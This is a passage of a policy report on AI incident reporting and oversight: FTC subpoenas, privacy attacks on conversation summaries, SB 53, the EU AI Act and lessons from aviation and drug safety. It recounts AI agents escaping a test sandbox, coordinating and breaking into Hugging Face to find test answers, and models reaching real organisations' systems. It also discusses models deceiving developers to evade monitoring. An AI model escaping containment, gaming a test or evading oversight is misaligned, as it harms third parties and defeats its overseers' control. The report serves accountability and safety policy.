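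Companies have less choice when a regulator demands their records. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can subpoena a company's documents and require its staff to testify.

A subpoena can obtain documents that a company would never volunteer, such as an internal estimate that contradicts a public statement. But the FTC's task is to stop unfair or deceptive practices, and it may have little interest in a failure that breaks no law. It generally has to keep the documents confidential unless it brings a case. A subpoena also mostly produces records that already exist, so a company that never measured a problem has no figure to hand over. Subpoenas are therefore most useful as a threat that supports the other two methods, because a company is more likely to report its numbers honestly if it knows that a regulator could check them against its files.

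### Privacy

All of this requires companies to examine conversations that many users consider private, including questions they are afraid to ask elsewhere. If people expect that a worrying message may bring the police, some will stop writing such messages, and the chatbot cannot then direct them to help. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes a further concern about how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state."

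Estimating a rate is much less intrusive than reporting a person, because it doesn't require anyone to know who the users are. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can make the summaries from a system like Clio reveal someone else's medical details by adding conversations to the data. They tested this with artificial medical conversations on their own copy of the system, not on Anthropic's.

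Anthropic had asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results of its pilot, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not properly test their kind of attack. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult, because the attacker would not know when the company would collect its sample or what the researchers were asking. That seems a fair defence of a small pilot, but it becomes weaker as more outsiders take part and learn the details of a study in advance. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare failures.

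Learning what happened to people after a conversation would intrude on them far more, because someone would have to link their messages to medical or other records. A provider could ask a random sample of users for permission and pay an independent university team to hold the data. But people hiding suicidal thoughts or drug use from their families would probably be among the least willing to agree.

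## Whether compulsory incident reports can fill the gaps

OpenAI could choose whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and, later, how much to tell the public. A legal duty to file incident reports would take away some of that choice. An incident report is a notice to an authority or database that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. In June 2024 companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes, according to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024). By December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws requiring reports, though some of the duties had yet to begin.

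### The case for compulsion

A company that voluntarily reports an incident attracts criticism that a silent competitor avoids. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give this as one reason to require reporting by law. Another is that AI companies know far more about their models than governments do, and incidents are among the best evidence for settling disagreements about the risks.

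Events in the summer of 2026 showed both the value of disclosure and the weakness of leaving it to companies. After OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs, which it might never have done if OpenAI had kept quiet. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems because someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described the search at a hearing in August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

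In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that other developers' silence did not prove they had avoided such incidents. Meta, one of the companies it named, disclosed one soon afterwards. OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete too. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked the company to an earlier incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

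### What the laws require

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and this results in death or injury;
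- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically. Having three state laws therefore doesn't widen the range of incidents that companies must report.

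The EU's threshold is much lower. Article 55 of its AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers of these models must report serious incidents, which include a single death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. They also include serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

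The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. The Code also tells them to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media. Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

Article 73 of the Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in August that the first major amendment to the Act had come into force. The amendment postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, so Article 73 has little to apply to yet.

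California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Their operators will have to report how often they referred users to a crisis service and describe how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
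| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death | National market regulators | Largely postponed |
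| SB 243 (California) | Once a year | Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | Reports start in July 2027 |

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. If one became law, a company that had to satisfy the regulator before releasing a model would have less control over what the government learns.

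### The Hugging Face break-in

The first major test of SB 53 came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a sealed test environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they found, and 700 joined the attack.

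Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear from public information at the time whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking rather than elicit deception, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply, although KQED took the opposite view. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the break-in fell far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses that the law describes.

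Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for compulsory reporting. He said the public knew about this and similar incidents only because companies had chosen to disclose them. Arnold and Llerena criticise the law for requiring a company to establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, since reports are partly meant to help the authorities discover such things.

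Even a compulsory report might have revealed little. California's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It does not cover how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, or whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. Earlier behaviour mattered in this case because OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. OpenAI later admitted outside investigators, but they agreed to study only 18 days in June and July, and not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

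OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. In November, his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

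### How many reports companies have filed

No official count of reports under SB 53 was public by early December 2026. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the state's online portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

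SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The state may share them with legislators, the governor and the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even these copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that combines the incidents and names no company. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January and none as filed yet. In Europe, the AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives under Article 55.

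### The six failure classes under these laws

The table shows whether the duties now in force or about to begin would produce a report on each type of failure that public testing tends to miss.

| Failure class | California, New York and Illinois | EU, Article 55 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous capabilities | Only after catastrophic harm | Only after serious harm | No |
| Private harms | Almost never, because an ordinary suicide or overdose meets none of the definitions | Yes, if the provider connects its model to a death or serious harm to health | Only a yearly count of crisis referrals |
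| Slow effects | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Rarely tried inputs | Only if the result meets one of the four definitions | Only if serious harm follows | No |
| Errors that look right | Almost never | Only if serious harm follows and someone traces it to the answer | No |
| Deployments the public cannot see | Sometimes, since deceiving the developer can count without any injury | Possibly, if serious harm follows | No |

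SB 53's other requirements do more than its incident reports to address hazardous capabilities and internal use. When large developers release a frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Both duties apply even if no accident has occurred. But the companies do the assessments themselves, and the summaries about internal use are confidential.

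Reporting thresholds exclude many serious cases. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, far fewer than the 50 in the definition used by California's SB 53. The attack also did not require a model that had escaped control or given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction. Deaths from separate incidents can't be combined to reach the threshold, because the definition refers to a single incident. If 60 people in different cities killed themselves after conversations with the same chatbot, their deaths would count as 60 incidents, and none would qualify.

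SB 243 addresses suicide directly, but the annual total that operators must report counts crisis referrals, not deaths. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those messages counted as a referral, his conversations would have added more than 100 to an operator's total, but his death would not have been counted. The total may also rise because a chatbot has become better at recognising distress.

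A lower threshold helps only if the provider knows about the harm. OpenAI had all of Bowen Wan's messages, but they stopped when she died, and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. If she had lived in France, Article 55 would probably have covered her case, yet OpenAI might have learned of it only when her parents sued. A report at that stage would describe a death already in the newspapers, but unlike news coverage, it would help regulators compare companies and demand further information.

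Companies can fail to recognise incidents in their own systems too. Hugging Face detected the break-in and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with duties based on risk assessments. Unless the law sets minimum requirements, a company can reduce what it has to disclose by assessing its models less thoroughly.

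Slow effects do not fit an incident report. If a chatbot makes each of its users slightly lonelier over three years, there is no date to enter on California's form and no single person whose case proves the harm. A law could instead require large providers to pay for independent trials and publish the results.

### Drug side effects

Medicine has decades of experience with this kind of reporting. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects people had suffered with those that reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Some studies of general practice found that serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but most still went unreported.

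With that much variation, the number of cases is hard to estimate from the number of reports. Ten reports would mean about 56 cases if 82% went unreported, and 500 if 98% did.

Many of the systems behind these figures relied on doctors to report voluntarily, so the figures do not show that compulsory reporting fails. In the United States, drug companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, but they usually hear about a reaction from a doctor or patient, who generally has no duty to report it. AI companies have one advantage, which is that they hold a record of what the chatbot said. But they usually can't see the harm, as a doctor examining a patient can.

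### Near misses in aviation

Aviation shows how to collect reports of events in which nobody was hurt. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

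The Hugging Face break-in was a near miss in this sense, at least in terms of injuries. An AI version of the system could accept reports from engineers who see a model get out of a test environment, even if it does no damage. SB 53 already protects staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, but only if their job is to deal with critical safety incidents. The law doesn't reduce penalties for a company or its staff if they admit a mistake.

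Aviation's leniency would be harder to copy with AI companies. A pilot who reports an error is one of many, and may die if the problem isn't fixed. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Leniency might also protect a company from the consequences of a decision it made knowingly. A more reasonable policy would protect engineers who report promptly but leave the company liable for harm to other people.

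### Why reports alone give no rate

Suppose company A files 40 reports in a year and company B files 10. If people had 4 billion conversations with A's chatbot and 200 million with B's, A has one report per 100 million conversations and B has one per 20 million, so B looks five times as bad as A despite filing fewer reports.

That ranking may be wrong too. If A reports only 5% of its incidents and B reports half, A had 800 incidents and B had 20, which is one per 5 million conversations for A and one per 10 million for B. A regulator therefore needs to know how much people use each product and what share of incidents each company reports. Companies can easily supply usage figures from their telemetry, but estimating the share reported requires someone to look for incidents that the company missed or left out.

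In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop recommend that governments combine information about how people use AI with reports of incidents and studies of its effects. A regulator could then compare an increase in harmful medical advice with the growth in medical questions. Without that comparison, the regulator might blame a new model for an increase that came from having more users.

### Reports from users

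Reports could come from individuals as well as companies. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, should be able to report bad experiences to an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on them. This organisation could be the developer, a business customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The US system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines works this way. Officials investigate when they receive more reports of a certain reaction than they would expect anyway, as they did with heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination.

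This differs from most existing collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers reports from the world's news. Dai and colleagues note that such collections mostly contain separate news events, which can involve any kind of AI system. One entry concerned police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. The databases help people learn what kinds of harm have occurred, but they share the gaps of the press they draw on, so a death that no journalist heard about will probably not appear.

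Social media has a similar bias. Dai and colleagues say users' posts revealed GPT-4o's flattery, but argue that posts mainly reveal problems that are likely to go viral. A private form would let someone report an embarrassing conversation without making it public, and could collect unremarkable complaints that only become important when there are hundreds of them.

The formula N × t × r × s shows how much a form could help. The less visible failure in the earlier example, which only one affected user in 100 recognised, had about a 1% chance of producing at least one public report. If a good form persuaded half of the users who recognised the failure to report it, that chance would rise to about 39%, but the form would still collect no reports from the 99 in 100 affected users who saw nothing wrong.

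Combining reports can reveal some harms that no individual could prove. Dai and colleagues imagine a bank whose algorithm rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. If many rejected applicants report suspected discrimination and describe their circumstances, an outside group may find the pattern and gather evidence for a lawsuit. Because people who suspect discrimination would be more likely to report, the pattern would justify an investigation but would not prove discrimination.

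California's portal is open to the public, but unlike the system Dai and colleagues propose, it is limited to reports of critical safety incidents, which few users will ever witness. It would be the wrong place for a father to report a disturbing conversation he found on his son's phone. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from members of the public. Dai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no public system of the kind they propose was in mainstream use for AI.

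### Over-reporting, secrecy and cost

A lower threshold could bury serious incidents among trivial ones. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If 100,000 reports arrived in a year and each took half an hour to review, reviewing them would take about 28 full-time staff. California or the EU could afford that, but reviewers who understand AI are scarce. Penalties for omissions also give companies a reason to report doubtful cases. Under SB 53 the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face it, so under-reporting is a greater danger in California than over-reporting.

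Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden of reporting. A company still dealing with an emergency could send a short notice and give the details later. It could combine less urgent events into periodic reports, and regulators could stop requiring reports of a kind of incident once they understood it well. Companies would then fill out the demanding forms only for the worst cases. Regulators would need the power to adjust the rules without a new law each time.

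Whether the reports should be secret is a harder question. California's legislature exempted them from public records requests, arguing that disclosure might threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a way of making a pathogen, but a poor one to withhold the number of reports, the general type of each incident or whether the developer has fixed the problem. A report that only a state agency reads also gets no scrutiny from outside government. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in, for example, people outside government, including staff at rival companies, quickly began asking the questions that its summary had left open.

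Secrecy can also keep information from officials who could act on it. A state emergency office may be unable to judge a new form of deception by a model, but Britain's AI Security Institute or a US security agency might recognise it. Arnold and Llerena therefore criticise rules in some states that limit the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use. Officials could share the technical details in confidence and publish a plain account later, much as the coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed would do.

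### What would show that the laws work

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says California must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The number of reports will not show whether companies are reporting enough, because an increase could mean that AI has become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest.

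Inspections would be a better test. Suppose inspectors searched a random sample of companies' records and found 40 incidents that met the legal definition. If the companies had reported 30 of them, the reporting rate would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 86%. Repeating the inspections each year would show whether reporting was improving. The inspectors would need access to test logs as well as public products, and they would still miss harms that did not appear in the records.

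Regulators should also record whether they first learned of each serious incident from the company or from a journalist, victim or lawyer. These records would show whether compulsory reports are producing new information or mostly adding paperwork about incidents the press has already covered.

The reported information then has to be used to prevent further incidents. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and that investigations of transport accidents have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. For AI, a regulator could warn every developer about a fault that one of them had reported, then check six months later how many had tested for it and how many still had it. Anthropic's search of its logs after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that such warnings could work quickly.

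California's first annual summary may contain no incidents. That could mean that no serious incidents occurred, that companies failed to report the ones that did, or that the definition excluded them. The state could help readers tell these apart by also listing the incidents it had examined and judged to fall below the threshold, starting with those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If that list keeps growing while official reports stay at zero, the legislature should lower the threshold.
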